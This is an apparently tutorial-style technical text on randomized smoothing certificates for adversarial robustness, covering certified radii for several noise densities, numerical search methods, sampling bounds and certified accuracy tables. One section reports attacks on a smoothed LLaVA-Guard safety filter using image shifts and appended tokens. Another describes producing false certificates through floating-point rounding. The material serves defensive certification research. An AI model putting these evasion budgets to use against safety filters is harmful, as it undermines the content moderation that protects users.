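The density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_∞/λ) has dependent coordinates, but its scores are simple. Suppose the attacker moves the first coordinate upward. Where the first noise coordinate is the largest in absolute value, the score is 1/λ if that coordinate is positive and −1/λ if it is negative. Elsewhere the score is 0. By symmetry, these three cases have probabilities 1/(2d), 1/(2d) and 1 − 1/d.

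The fastest-growing region takes the points with score 1/λ first and then has to use points with score 0. Hence ω(p) = p/λ for p up to 1/(2d), and ω(p) = 1/(2dλ) from there to one half. If 1 − p_A is at least 1/(2d), the integral runs only over the constant part, and the ℓ1 radius is

R = 2dλ(p_A − 1/2).

For p_A above 1 − 1/(2d), the radius is λ(d − 1) − λ log(2d(1 − p_A)). With d = 3,072, the first formula holds for vote shares up to 0.99984.

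If we hold the noise per coordinate fixed, the radius doesn't grow with the size of the image. A standard deviation of σ per coordinate requires λ ≈ √3σ/d, which cancels the factor d and gives a radius close to 2√3σ(p_A − 1/2), the radius for uniform noise on a cube. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this radius is 0.692 and the uniform one is 0.693. Unlike the uniform radius, this one has no upper limit as p_A approaches 1, but the difference hardly matters in practice. Here λ is only 0.00028, so each tenfold reduction in 1 − p_A adds just 0.0006 to the radius.

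The differential method is nearly tight on this density when d is large. Under a shift of t along an axis, the region where the ratio Q/P exceeds 1 gains probability t/(2dλ), up to a correction from noise vectors whose other coordinates are all smaller than t/2 in absolute value. With thousands of coordinates, such vectors practically never occur.

### What the small steps cost

For one-dimensional Cauchy noise, we can calculate the loss exactly. The score is 2z/(1 + z²), which peaks at z = 1 and falls back towards 0 in the tail. Since z and 1/z have the same score, the fastest-growing region of probability p < 1/2 is an interval from k to 1/k, with arctan k = π(1/2 − p)/2. Its rate is

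ω(p) = q(k) − q(1/k) = (1/π)(1 − k²)/(1 + k²) = sin(πp)/π,

and the integral of π/sin(πp) from 1 − p_A to 1/2 gives

R = −log tan(π(1 − p_A)/2).

For p_A = 0.9, this is 1.843, while the exact radius is 2.115. The shortfall grows with the vote share:

| p_A | Exact radius | Differential method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.184 | 1.124 |
| 0.9 | 2.115 | 1.843 |
| 0.99 | 7.853 | 4.154 |

The method is loose because it allows the worst region to change after every tiny step, whereas the regions of a real classifier stay fixed during an attack. When b is 0.1, the fastest-growing region is the interval from 0.73 to 1.38. This interval never holds more than 20% of the noise, wherever the attacker moves it, so a rival class that occupies only this interval can never become the predicted class. The differential bound assumes that the rival's region changes to a faster-growing one as soon as this interval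 stops being the fastest.

The differential method is the limit of splitting a shift into smaller and smaller steps. At a shift of 2.115, it guarantees A a share of 0.414, while splitting the shift into two steps guarantees 0.442.

Although this radius is smaller, it holds for a whole ball in any number of dimensions. If the noise coordinates are independent Cauchy variables and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget, the fastest single step is along an axis, so ω(p) is the same as in one dimension. At p_A = 0.99, the radius of 4.154 is therefore sound for any d, whereas 7.853 fails in two dimensions, as the attack on both coordinates showed.

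Yang and colleagues also checked the method on round noise with density proportional to exp(−√d‖z‖₂) against ℓ2 attacks, where numerical integration gives the exact radius. They found the method slightly loose for d = 2 and d = 4, and could not distinguish its radius from the exact one for d = 32 and d = 1,024.

### ℓ∞ attacks

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of r can change every coordinate by r, which makes a shift of ℓ2 length r√d. For Gaussian noise, the certified shifts are exactly those with ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the ℓ∞ radius is

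R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d.

With d = 3,072, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this is 0.0116. One step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or 0.0039, so the certificate covers a change of just under three steps in every pixel value.

Uniform noise on a cube does far worse. If every coordinate moves by r, the two cubes overlap on a fraction (1 − r/(2λ))^d of their volume, and A keeps its majority up to

R = 2λ(1 − (3/2 − p_A)^(1/d)).

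At the same σ and p_A, the radius is 0.0003, about one fourteenth of a step. Pixel values in an image file change by whole steps, so this certificate doesn't rule out any actual attack on such a file.

The differential method would give 2λ(p_A − 1/2)/d, or 0.00023, because it uses the initial rate d/(2λ) throughout, although the actual loss slows as the overlap shrinks.

For Laplace noise, the score in the direction (1, …, 1) is 1/λ times the sum of d random signs. For large d, this sum is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation √d, so the radius is approximately λΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. For the density proportional to exp(−‖z‖_∞/λ), only the coordinate with the largest absolute value affects the score, which is 1/λ or −1/λ with equal probability, so the rate is ω(p) = p/λ and the ℓ∞ radius is −λ log(2(1 − p_A)).

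The following radii are for d = 3,072, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. The last column gives the ℓ∞ radius in steps of 1/255.

| Noise | ℓ1 radius | ℓ∞ radius | Pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.641 | 0.0116 | 2.9 |
| Laplace | 0.569 | 0.0082 | 2.1 |
| Uniform on a cube | 0.693 | 0.0003 | 0.07 |
| exp(−‖z‖_∞/λ) | 0.692 | 0.0005 | 0.12 |

The two cube-shaped densities have the largest ℓ1 radii and by far the smallest ℓ∞ radii.

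### Matching the shape of the noise to the norm

A calculation in the plane shows why the ranking changes with the norm. For uniform noise on a shape of area 1, the rate ω depends only on the shape and the attacker's norm, not on p. A smaller ω gives a larger radius for vote shares close to one half.

| Shape | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
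| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Each shape is best against one attacker. The ℓ1 attacker uncovers area fastest by shifting the shape along an axis, and the ℓ∞ attacker by shifting it diagonally. The ℓ2 attacker can shift it in whichever direction uncovers the most area.

Yang and colleagues prove more generally that the set with the smallest worst initial loss for a given volume is the Wulff crystal of the attacker's ball. The name comes from a physicist who in 1901 described the shape a crystal takes to minimize its surface energy. The Wulff crystal is a cube for ℓ1 attacks and a round ball for ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve rhombic faces, in three.

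Their theorem extends to non-uniform densities, but it compares only densities whose level sets enclose the same volumes. Because it minimizes ω(1/2), it also identifies the best shape only for inputs where A barely has a majority. The limit on vote share matters because, in the earlier comparison at equal variance, Laplace noise has a larger ℓ1 radius than uniform noise once the vote share is high enough.

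The crystal for ℓ∞ attacks in thousands of dimensions is too complicated to sample from. According to Yang and colleagues, a round ball comes close to the crystal's performance as d grows, but a cube and a high-dimensional diamond do not. They also prove that no noise, whatever its shape, can improve on the Gaussian's 1/√d scaling by more than a constant factor if the certificate uses only vote shares.

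## Computing the radius when there is no closed form

The differential method works for many noise densities, but its radius can be far too small, as the Cauchy example showed. If a density has no closed-form radius, a computer can apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma directly. It finds the worst-case region for one shift, computes class A's guaranteed probability under that shift, and adjusts the shift's length until this probability is one half.

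### Two nested searches

The algorithm takes the noise density q, the lower bound p_A and a direction u of length 1 in the attacker's norm. It returns the largest t for which A keeps its majority under the shift δ = tu.

1. Start with the interval from 0 to T, where T is a shift length known to be too long.
2. Let t be the midpoint of the interval, and find the threshold κ for which Pr_P[L < log κ] = p_A.
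3. Compute A's guaranteed share after the shift, β_δ(p_A) = Pr_Q[L < log κ].
4. If this share is above one half, move the lower end of the interval up to t. Otherwise, move the upper end down to t.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the interval is short enough, then return its lower end.

Any region with probability p_A under P gives a value for T, because the adversary could choose it. For Cauchy noise with p_A = 0.9, the half-line gives T = 3.078. At the first midpoint, 1.539, A's guaranteed share is 0.63, which is above 1/2, so the lower end moves up to 1.539. At the next midpoint, 2.309, the share is 0.46, which is below 1/2, so the upper end moves down to 2.309. After ten halvings, the interval is 0.003 long and contains the exact radius, 2.115.

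Step 2 also uses bisection, because Pr_P[L < log κ] never decreases as κ grows. With 20 halvings for t and 40 for each κ, the algorithm evaluates the distribution of L about 800 times. It never runs the neural network, so its running time depends only on how hard that distribution is to compute.

The searches stop at finite precision, so Delattre and colleagues use the lower end of the final interval for κ, which makes A's region, and therefore its share after the shift, too small. They also return the lower end of the interval for the radius. Stopping early can therefore make the radius too small, but never too large. If L has ties at the threshold, step 3 can use the bound κp_A − E_P[max(κ − e^L, 0)], which is sound for every κ.

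The search over t is valid only if A's guaranteed share never rises as the shift grows. The share can rise when the noise distribution has gaps. Suppose the noise is uniform on ten intervals of length 1, separated by gaps of length 1, and p_A = 0.9. A shift of 1 moves every interval into a gap, so A's guaranteed share is 0. A shift of 2 moves each interval onto the next one, and only a tenth of the shifted noise falls outside the original intervals, so the share is 0.8. The true radius is 0.4, but a search that starts with T = 8 accepts 4 and 6, rejects 7 and ends at 6.14.

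The guaranteed share never rises as the shift grows if, for every level, the points where q exceeds that level form a convex set. This holds for all log-concave densities and for round densities that fall with distance from the centre. As with round noise, the guaranteed share then depends on how much two such sets overlap. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volumes of convex sets, this overlap never grows as one set slides away from the other.

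### Round noise, one sphere at a time

For round noise in d dimensions, the level set method of Yang and colleagues reduces the d-dimensional integral for the distribution of L to a one-dimensional integral. The method splits the noise distribution into surfaces of constant density, which are spheres when the noise is round.

Let q(ε) = q̄(‖ε‖₂), where q̄ is a decreasing function, and let t be the ℓ2 length of the shift δ. In the worst case, the rival class occupies the points where Q(z) > κP(z). On the sphere of radius r around x, the density of P is q̄(r), so these are the points less than s away from x + δ, where q̄(s) = κq̄(r). They form a cap of the sphere centered on the direction of δ.

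To measure the cap, let v be the cosine of the angle between z − x and δ. The squared distance from z to x + δ is r² + t² − 2rtv, so the cap is the set where

v > (r² + t² − s²)/(2rt).

For a random point on a sphere in d dimensions, (1 + v)/2 has a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. Let B be its distribution function, with B = 0 below 0 and B = 1 above 1. The distribution is symmetric, so the cap's share of the sphere is

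B((s² − (r − t)²)/(4rt)).

If κq̄(r) is above the density's peak, no point on the sphere qualifies and the share is 0.

Under Q, the spheres are centred at x + δ. On the sphere of radius r, the rival takes the points more than s′ away from x, where q̄(s′) = q̄(r)/κ. Their share is

B(((r + t)² − s′²)/(4rt)).

Averaging each expression over the noise length r gives the rival's total share under P and under Q. The density of r is proportional to r^(d−1) q̄(r), so each average is a one-dimensional integral, even for an image with thousands of pixel values.

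With the density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ), the two distances are s = r − λ log κ and s′ = r + λ log κ. In three dimensions, the Beta distribution is uniform, so B(u) = u between 0 and 1 and we can do the integrals by hand. For p_A = 0.9, the rival class's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when κ ≈ 2.70 and t, the exact radius, is about 2.272λ.

The differential method also has a formula for this density,

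R = (d − 1)λ arctanh(1 − 2B⁻¹(1 − p_A)).

In three dimensions, the differential radius simplifies to λ log(p_A/(1 − p_A)). At p_A = 0.9 this is 2.197λ, which is 3% smaller than the exact radius.

This fits the numerical check by Yang and colleagues, in which the gap was visible only in low dimensions. In high dimensions, the length of the noise varies little compared with its average, so L depends mainly on its direction. One coordinate of a random direction is then nearly Gaussian, and the differential method is exact for Gaussian noise, so both radii approach the Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) as d grows.

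### Lookup tables

To avoid repeating the search for each of thousands of images, Yang and colleagues compute a table in advance. They choose radii r_1 < r_2 < … < r_N. For each r_i, they find the κ at which the rival's share under Q is one half and store the rival's share under P as p_i. A class with a share of at most p_i before the attack can't win a majority after a shift of length r_i.

For the three-dimensional example, three rows of such a table are:

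| Shift length r_i | Stored share p_i |
|---|---|
| 2.00λ | 0.1255 |
| 2.25λ | 0.1019 |
| 2.50λ | 0.0823 |

If p_A = 0.9, the other classes together have at most 0.1 of the votes. This is below 0.1019 but above 0.0823, so the table returns 2.25λ, slightly less than the exact radius of 2.272λ.

Rounding to the nearest entry would be unsound. For example, if the other classes have 0.09 of the votes, the exact radius is about 2.40λ but the nearest entry is 2.50λ, where another class could have a majority. Rounding down loses at most one step of the table, and a finer list of radii makes this loss as small as we like. The stored shares should also be rounded down.

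One table works for every base classifier and every image with the same number of pixel values. It also works for every noise scale, because multiplying λ by a constant multiplies all the radii by that constant. The method works for cubes as well as spheres, but for less symmetric densities the caps have shapes that are hard to measure.

### Noise with finitely many likelihood ratios

When the likelihood ratio takes finitely many values, a sum replaces the integral. The sort-and-fill algorithm of Lee and colleagues handles this case, and they mainly use it to certify against an attacker who may change any r pixel values by any amount. Their noise for this attacker has no density. It keeps each pixel value with probability α and changes it to each of the K other possible values with probability β = (1 − α)/K.

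Suppose that the attacker changes one pixel value, that there are 256 possible values and that α = 0.4, so β = 0.0024. The noisy inputs fall into three groups:

| Noisy value of the changed pixel | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| The original value | 0.4000 | 0.0024 |
| Any other value | 0.5976 | 0.5976 |
| The attacker's value | 0.0024 | 0.4000 |

The adversary assigns the groups to A from the top down. A's share under Q reaches one half when A has the whole first group and 0.4976 of the second, which is a vote share of 0.898. For two changed pixel values, the same calculation has five distinct ratios and requires a vote share of 0.998.

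Lee and colleagues group the noisy images by the number of pixel values that differ from the original image and the number that differ from the attacked one. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the probability of a single noisy image can be far too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to represent. Lee and colleagues therefore choose α to be a whole percentage, scale all the probabilities up to integers and use exact arithmetic on very large integers. Taking logarithms would also avoid the problem, but they warn that the rounding errors would be uncontrolled.

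The remaining divisions are rounded so that the required vote share comes out too high, by at most 10⁻²⁰ + α^d. The calculation needs to be done only once for each pair of α and r, and takes about four days for ImageNet and less than a second for the 28 × 28 images in MNIST.

Pixels that the attacker doesn't change contribute nothing to L, so we only have to count outcomes at the r changed positions. Delattre and colleagues group noisy text by the number of changed positions where it differs from the original and the number where it differs from the attacker's version. This gives (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 groups, which is 36 for r = 7, regardless of the input's length.

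Even when computed exactly, the certificate is pessimistic because it assumes the worst base classifier. Lee and colleagues tried every possible change of one or two pixels on a black-and-white version of MNIST. Their smoothed network classified 95.4% of the images correctly under every one-pixel change, and the certificate proved this for 92.1%. For two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%.

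### Mixed text and image inputs

Delattre and colleagues combine a sum over groups with the Gaussian formula, for an attacker who changes a text and an image together. Let P₁(w) and Q₁(w) be the probabilities of the noisy text w before and after the attack, and let γ(w) = Q₁(w)/P₁(w). Let m be the ℓ2 length of the image shift divided by σ. For a given w, the log ratio L is log γ(w) plus a Gaussian number with variance m² and mean −m²/2 under P or +m²/2 under Q. Summing over all noisy texts gives

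Pr_P[L < log κ] = Σ P₁(w) Φ((log κ − log γ(w))/m + m/2),

Pr_Q[L < log κ] = Σ Q₁(w) Φ((log κ − log γ(w))/m − m/2).

The first expression increases continuously with κ, so a simple search finds the κ that makes it equal to p_A. The second expression at that κ gives A's guaranteed share.

Suppose that the noisy text falls into the four cells of the earlier example, that p_A = 0.8, and that the attacker shifts the image by σ/2 as well as changing the text. The search gives κ ≈ 1.40 and a guaranteed share of 0.387 for A. The guaranteed share would be 0.45 if the attacker changed only the text, and 0.634 if the attacker shifted only the image. Applying these two single bounds one after the other is sound, but it guarantees only 0.266 at best.

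The search over the image shift m is valid because A's guaranteed share falls as m grows. Under P, the Gaussian factor in the likelihood ratio averages 1 for every m and spreads out as m grows. Multiplying it by the independent factor γ(w) preserves this spreading. The worst-case classifier gives A the points with the lowest ratios, and these ratios become lower on average as the spread increases. An appendix of the paper states the opposite, that the share grows with the shift, but an implementation should follow the theorem.

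By the same argument, a search along one direction is valid for noise with independent coordinates if each coordinate's density is positive everywhere and has a single peak. This covers independent Cauchy coordinates, whose joint density doesn't meet the convexity condition given above.

The type of text noise affects how much we can certify. Suppose the attacker appends d tokens (words or word pieces) and the noise replaces each of these positions with a fixed mask symbol with probability 0.25. Unless all d positions are masked, we can tell from the noisy text whether an attack took place. A's guaranteed share is then at most 0.25^d, which is 1.6% for three tokens. Delattre and colleagues therefore replace tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so the same noisy text can arise with or without the attack.

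They tested the certificate on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of text and images as safe or unsafe. The test used memes whose text and image are harmless separately but harmful together. On a subset of 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the averages were:

| Certificate | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
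| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint certificate's image radius assumes that the attacker also appends one token. Protection against an attacker who can replace tokens anywhere in the text was much weaker, averaging 0.33 tokens for the joint certificate and 1.02 for the text-only one.

The image radii are large because the attacker has to push the smoothed probability of "unsafe" below the filter's low threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. For Gaussian noise alone, a label with half the votes has a radius of 3.91σ under this rule. The certificate guarantees that a flagged input stays flagged, but it doesn't limit how often the filter flags harmless inputs.

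The paper also reports attacks on the smoothed filter within the certified limits, in which the label "safe" reached about 74% on average. Breaking the certificate would require more than 99.995%.

Computing the certificate takes less than a second per input. Running the model on 10,000 noisy copies at several text budgets brings the total to about 500 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for an image-only certificate. The method also works on tables with both numerical and categorical columns. In a test on census data, it certified over 30% of records against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.9 in the numerical columns, but it certified no records beyond 0.75 if the attacker could also change two categorical fields.

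### Sampling the likelihood ratio

Some densities are not spherically symmetric and have too many distinct likelihood ratios to enumerate. For these densities, we can estimate what we need to know about L by sampling, as long as we can evaluate q and draw noise from it.

It is easiest to bound the share of all the classes other than A. Before the attack, they have at most 1 − p_A of the votes. For any κ ≥ 0, their share after the attack is at most

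κ(1 − p_A) + E_Q[max(1 − κe^(−L), 0)].

We can write Q as the sum of κP and Q − κP. The other classes have mass at most κ(1 − p_A) under the first part, and their mass under the second is largest when they cover exactly the points where it is positive. Class A keeps its majority if these two maximum masses add up to less than one half.

The quantity inside the average lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error. The average over N independent samples from Q is too low by more than √(log(1/η)/(2N)) with probability at most η. With a million samples and η = 0.001, this margin is 0.0019. For Cauchy noise with p_A = 0.9, adding it to the average shortens the radius from 2.115 to 2.106.

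These samples take little compute, because each one requires evaluating q twice and doesn't involve the neural network. The margin also doesn't depend on the number of pixels. However, we have to choose κ and t before drawing the samples used in the bound. In practice, we can search with one batch of samples and then check the final choice with a new batch.

If the noise coordinates are independent, we can compute the distribution of L without sampling by combining the distributions of its terms, one for each changed coordinate. We round each term down to a grid of spacing h. Rounding down lowers the ratio, so the bound κp_A − E_P[max(κ − e^L, 0)] can only fall, and it falls by at most kh if the attacker changes k coordinates. When all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change, keeping kh below 0.001 requires a spacing of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

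### Automatic searches over direction

So far the attack has had a fixed direction. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) also automates the search over directions, for any continuous noise density and any ℓp norm.

Their method starts from a candidate direction and samples the noise to estimate the distribution of the likelihood ratio. From this it computes the thresholds for A's region and the runner-up's. A binary search then stretches or shrinks the shift until the estimated worst-case shares of the two classes are as close to equal as possible. The method improves the direction with particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidates moves through the space towards the best ones found so far. It outputs the length of the shortest shift at which the two classes tie. The search takes less than ten seconds per image.

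This output approximates the radius but doesn't certify it. Apart from sampling error, the length of any shift at which the two classes tie is an upper bound on the true radius, but some shorter shifts may be unsafe. If the swarm misses the worst direction, the reported radius is too large. In the earlier example of uniform noise on a cube, searching only along the coordinate axes would overstate the radius by a factor of 43. Sampling error can also put the result on either side of the tie, because the binary search converges to the tie itself.

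The paper supports its method by showing that the radii closely match the known formulas for Gaussian noise against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and for Laplace noise against ℓ1 attacks. In these cases the worst directions are highly symmetric, and the search starts from symmetric positions chosen separately for each norm, so the match doesn't guarantee that the search finds the worst direction for a new density. Hong and colleagues label their own radii "approximately tight" and those of earlier closed-form methods "strictly tight". They also report that no real attack broke their defence, but real attacks on a trained network rarely come close to the worst case over all classifiers.

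UniCR is more reliable as a check on published formulas. If it finds a tie well inside a published radius, the formula is wrong. This check could have caught the formula for Laplace noise at p_A = 1/2 that certifies shifts up to twice the correct length.

Hong and colleagues use their method mainly to find published radii that are too short. They conclude that the radius of Yang and colleagues for Pareto noise, a heavy-tailed density, is loose because it is smaller than their own. This is plausible, since the differential method is loose for heavy tails. But the gap could also exist because the swarm missed a worse direction.

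One of the paper's experiments trains the network with standard noise and then tunes the noise density for each test input to enlarge that input's radius. The resulting certificate assumes that the classifier uses the same noise at x and at x + δ, so it doesn't cover the case where the classifier tunes the noise again on the attacked input and chooses a different density.

### Errors that make a radius too long

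A numerical radius is sound only if no approximation can lengthen it. The hardest error to rule out is missing the worst perturbation direction. The safest remedy is to prove that one direction is the worst, as is possible for spherically symmetric noise and an ℓ2 attacker. Without such a proof, the differential method gives a shorter radius that holds in every direction.

In two or three dimensions, we can also check a grid of shifts. A's guaranteed shares for two different shifts differ by at most the total variation distance between the two shifted noise distributions. For two independent Cauchy coordinates, this is at most the ℓ1 distance between the shifts divided by π. By symmetry, testing an ℓ1 radius of 5 requires checking only the shifts from (5, 0) to (2.5, 2.5). If we check 126 equally spaced shifts, every shift on that segment is within ℓ1 distance 0.02 of one of them. If all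 126 guaranteed shares are above 0.507, we have proved the radius. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension, so this is impractical for whole images.

Sampling error can affect both the estimate of p_A and the estimate of L's distribution, so each needs its own margin, and their failure probabilities add up. If we check many shifts by sampling, each check adds its own failure probability. A search with a thousand checks and a total failure probability of 0.001 can allow each check only one in a million. With a million samples per check, this stricter limit raises the margin from 0.0019 to 0.0026.

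Numerical integration can overestimate or underestimate an integral. For the lookup table, we therefore compute an upper bound U on the rival's share under Q and a lower bound V on its share under P, by bounding the integrand on each small interval of noise lengths. The entry V − (U − ½)/κ is then valid for any κ > 0, so the table remains sound even if the search for κ is inexact.

Rounding errors also occur when the computer adds noise to the image, before any radius is calculated. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a case where the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point that has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. The paper also uses this effect to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10 images.

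The proof assumes that the noisy input has a density, so that any value can arise from x as well as from x + δ. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and the rounded noisy inputs that can arise from x may differ from those that can arise from x + δ. A base classifier can then tell the two apart by their last digits, however similar the ideal distributions are. The certificate is supposed to hold for every base classifier, so one such classifier refutes it.

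For quantized inputs, such as images with 256 levels per pixel value, Voráček and Hein propose a sound procedure that is essentially as fast as the standard one and assumes only access to a fair coin. On the image classifiers they tested, the two procedures gave very similar certificates. False certificates from the standard procedure may therefore be rare for ordinary networks, but a base classifier built to exploit the rounding could still produce them.

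Recent work doesn't always deal with this problem. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) recertified a published CIFAR-10 classifier in about two hours. It identifies the exact code version and counts an image as certified at a given radius only if its certified radius is strictly larger. It also records the numerical precision, but explicitly does not claim soundness against an adversary who exploits floating-point rounding.

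## From sampled votes to certified accuracy

Every radius so far depends on p_A, which we have to estimate from noisy copies of the input because a neural network's decision regions are too complicated to integrate over. If the sample overrepresents the winning class, the radius comes out too large, so we need a lower bound on p_A that allows for sampling error.

### Bounding the winner's share

Cohen and colleagues gave the procedure that Yang and colleagues and many others later followed. It has a failure probability η, usually 0.001.

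1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate, A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the number k that it labels A.
3. Convert k into a lower bound p_A that exceeds the true share with probability at most η.
4. If p_A is above 1/2, return A and the radius for p_A. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no answer.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. If the true share is p, the number of A votes among n copies has a binomial distribution. Given k observed A votes, the lower bound is the value of p at which k or more A votes would have probability exactly η. A smaller share would make so high a count even less likely, so the bound exceeds the true share with probability at most η. This holds for every n, without a large-sample approximation.

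If 80,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A, the bound is 0.796, and the Gaussian radius is 0.828σ instead of the 0.842σ that a true share of 0.8 would give. If 80 of 100 copies vote for A, the bound is only about 0.65 and the radius about 0.39σ.

The second batch has to be new because the class that wins the first batch may have won by chance, so its share of that batch tends to be too high. Suppose two classes each have a true share of exactly half the votes. If we used the same sample to choose the candidate and bound its share, chance could produce a false certificate for either class, and the failure probability would be about 2η. With separate batches, a poor choice in step 1 does not affect soundness. A runner-up chosen by mistake has a true share below half, so step 4 almost always abstains.

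The guarantee applies to each run of the procedure separately, and each run may fail with probability 0.001. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, up to ten certificates could therefore be false on average, which is why Cohen and colleagues call their certified accuracies "approximate". They derive a correction but omit it because it is negligible when η is small.

The procedure sets p_B = 1 − p_A because a separate bound on the runner-up would need its own share of the failure probability, and the sample would also have to identify the runner-up. This choice requires no extra votes, but a class with 45% of the votes gets no certificate, even if no other class has more than 5%.

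Predicting with the smoothed classifier takes far fewer votes than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure counts the votes for the top two classes and abstains unless a binomial test rules out a tie. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 votes and abstained on 12% of the images. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 votes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate without leaving the certified radius by choosing a shift that leaves A's probability just above one half. The smoothed classifier g still returns A there, but a sample of votes can't confirm it.

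### The cap on the radius

Suppose that all n copies vote for A. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then the p for which pⁿ = η, so p_A = η^(1/n). With 100,000 votes and η = 0.001, this is 0.99993. No input can get a better bound, even if the base classifier returns A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The largest possible ℓ1 radii, in multiples of σ, are:

| Unanimous votes | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
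|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 3.03 | 1.71 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 4.66 | 1.73 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 6.28 | 1.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 7.91 | 1.73 |

The cap on the ℓ2 radius is the same for Gaussian noise. Sampling barely affects the radius for uniform noise, which is limited anyway. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a 4σ radius under Gaussian noise takes roughly 10⁵ votes. The formula gives about 218,000 votes for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ.

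Reaching these caps also requires every copy to vote for the same class. If one of the 100,000 copies votes for another class, the Gaussian radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.74σ and the Laplace radius from 6.28σ to 6.08σ.

### Certified accuracy under Gaussian noise

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, at several noise levels and reported the best classifier for each ℓ2 radius. At radius 0.5, the best one had a certified accuracy of 49% and classified 67% of images correctly without an attack. The corresponding figures were 37% and 57% at radius 1.0, and 12% and 44% at radius 3.0. Random guessing would get 0.1% right. These percentages come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a standard error of about two points.

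The cap explains part of this decline. A classifier with σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius above 0.95, so larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. The paper wrongly attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. At that noise level, 100,000 votes can't certify a radius above 1.91, so the figure presumably belongs to σ = 1.

A better base classifier raises these numbers without any change to the proof. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* compares a ResNet-50 with a pipeline in which a diffusion model (a type of image generator) removes the noise and a large transformer then classifies the cleaned image. The lemma applies with the whole pipeline as f. At radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the certified accuracy was 47.6% for the ResNet and 51.6% for the pipeline. The pipeline certified 68.4% of all images at that radius, so about a quarter of its certified answers were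 wrong.

### Uniform against Laplace noise

The main comparison of noise densities for ℓ1 attacks dates from 2020. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet 40-2 on CIFAR-10, adding the same kind of noise in training as in certification. They used seven noise levels, from σ = 0.15 to σ = 1.5, and eight more, up to 3.5, for cube-shaped noise. They chose the class with 64 votes and bounded its share with 100,000, at η = 0.001. For each radius they reported the best noise level, so different columns can come from different networks. The certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

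| Data and noise | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |

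Stability training penalizes the network when its output on a noisy image differs from its output on the clean one. The table has no row for Laplace noise with stability training, so the fair comparison is between the first two rows for each dataset. Uniform noise gives higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise at every radius. The comparison is less fair at the larger radii, because Laplace noise wasn't tested at noise levels above 1.5. Uniform noise needed higher levels, since it can't certify radius 4 with σ below 2.3, but Laplace noise might have gained from them too. This has little effect on the results at radius 0.5 or 1.0, where small noise levels suffice.

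The result is consistent with the closed forms, even though Laplace noise has the largest radius of the three there for vote shares above about 95%. A designer who wants a given radius can choose σ, so the relevant number is the vote share that the radius requires. A radius equal to σ requires a vote share of 78.9% with uniform noise, 84.1% with Gaussian noise and 87.8% with Laplace noise. Uniform noise requires the smallest share up to a radius of about 1.5σ.

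Even this doesn't settle the matter, because a network's vote share depends on the type of noise. Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at equal σ. A fully connected network, whose structure ignores which pixels are neighbours, was equally accurate under Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. AlexNet, an early convolutional network that applies the same small filters across the whole image, was much more accurate under uniform noise, and the gap was wider still for the Wide ResNet. Uniform noise also gave the fully connected network its highest certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin. They conclude that most of the gain from uniform noise comes from training, and the rest from the larger radius at a given vote share.

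To find out why convolutional networks do better with uniform noise, they rotated either the images or the noise by a fixed random-looking rotation of the 3,072-dimensional input space. Rotating the noise removed the difference between the densities, while rotating the images only reduced it. A rotation preserves the noise's size and overall shape, so the advantage must depend on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel, in combination with the network and the images. Every network had its best clean accuracy under the noise it was trained on, so training on one noise and testing on another didn't help.

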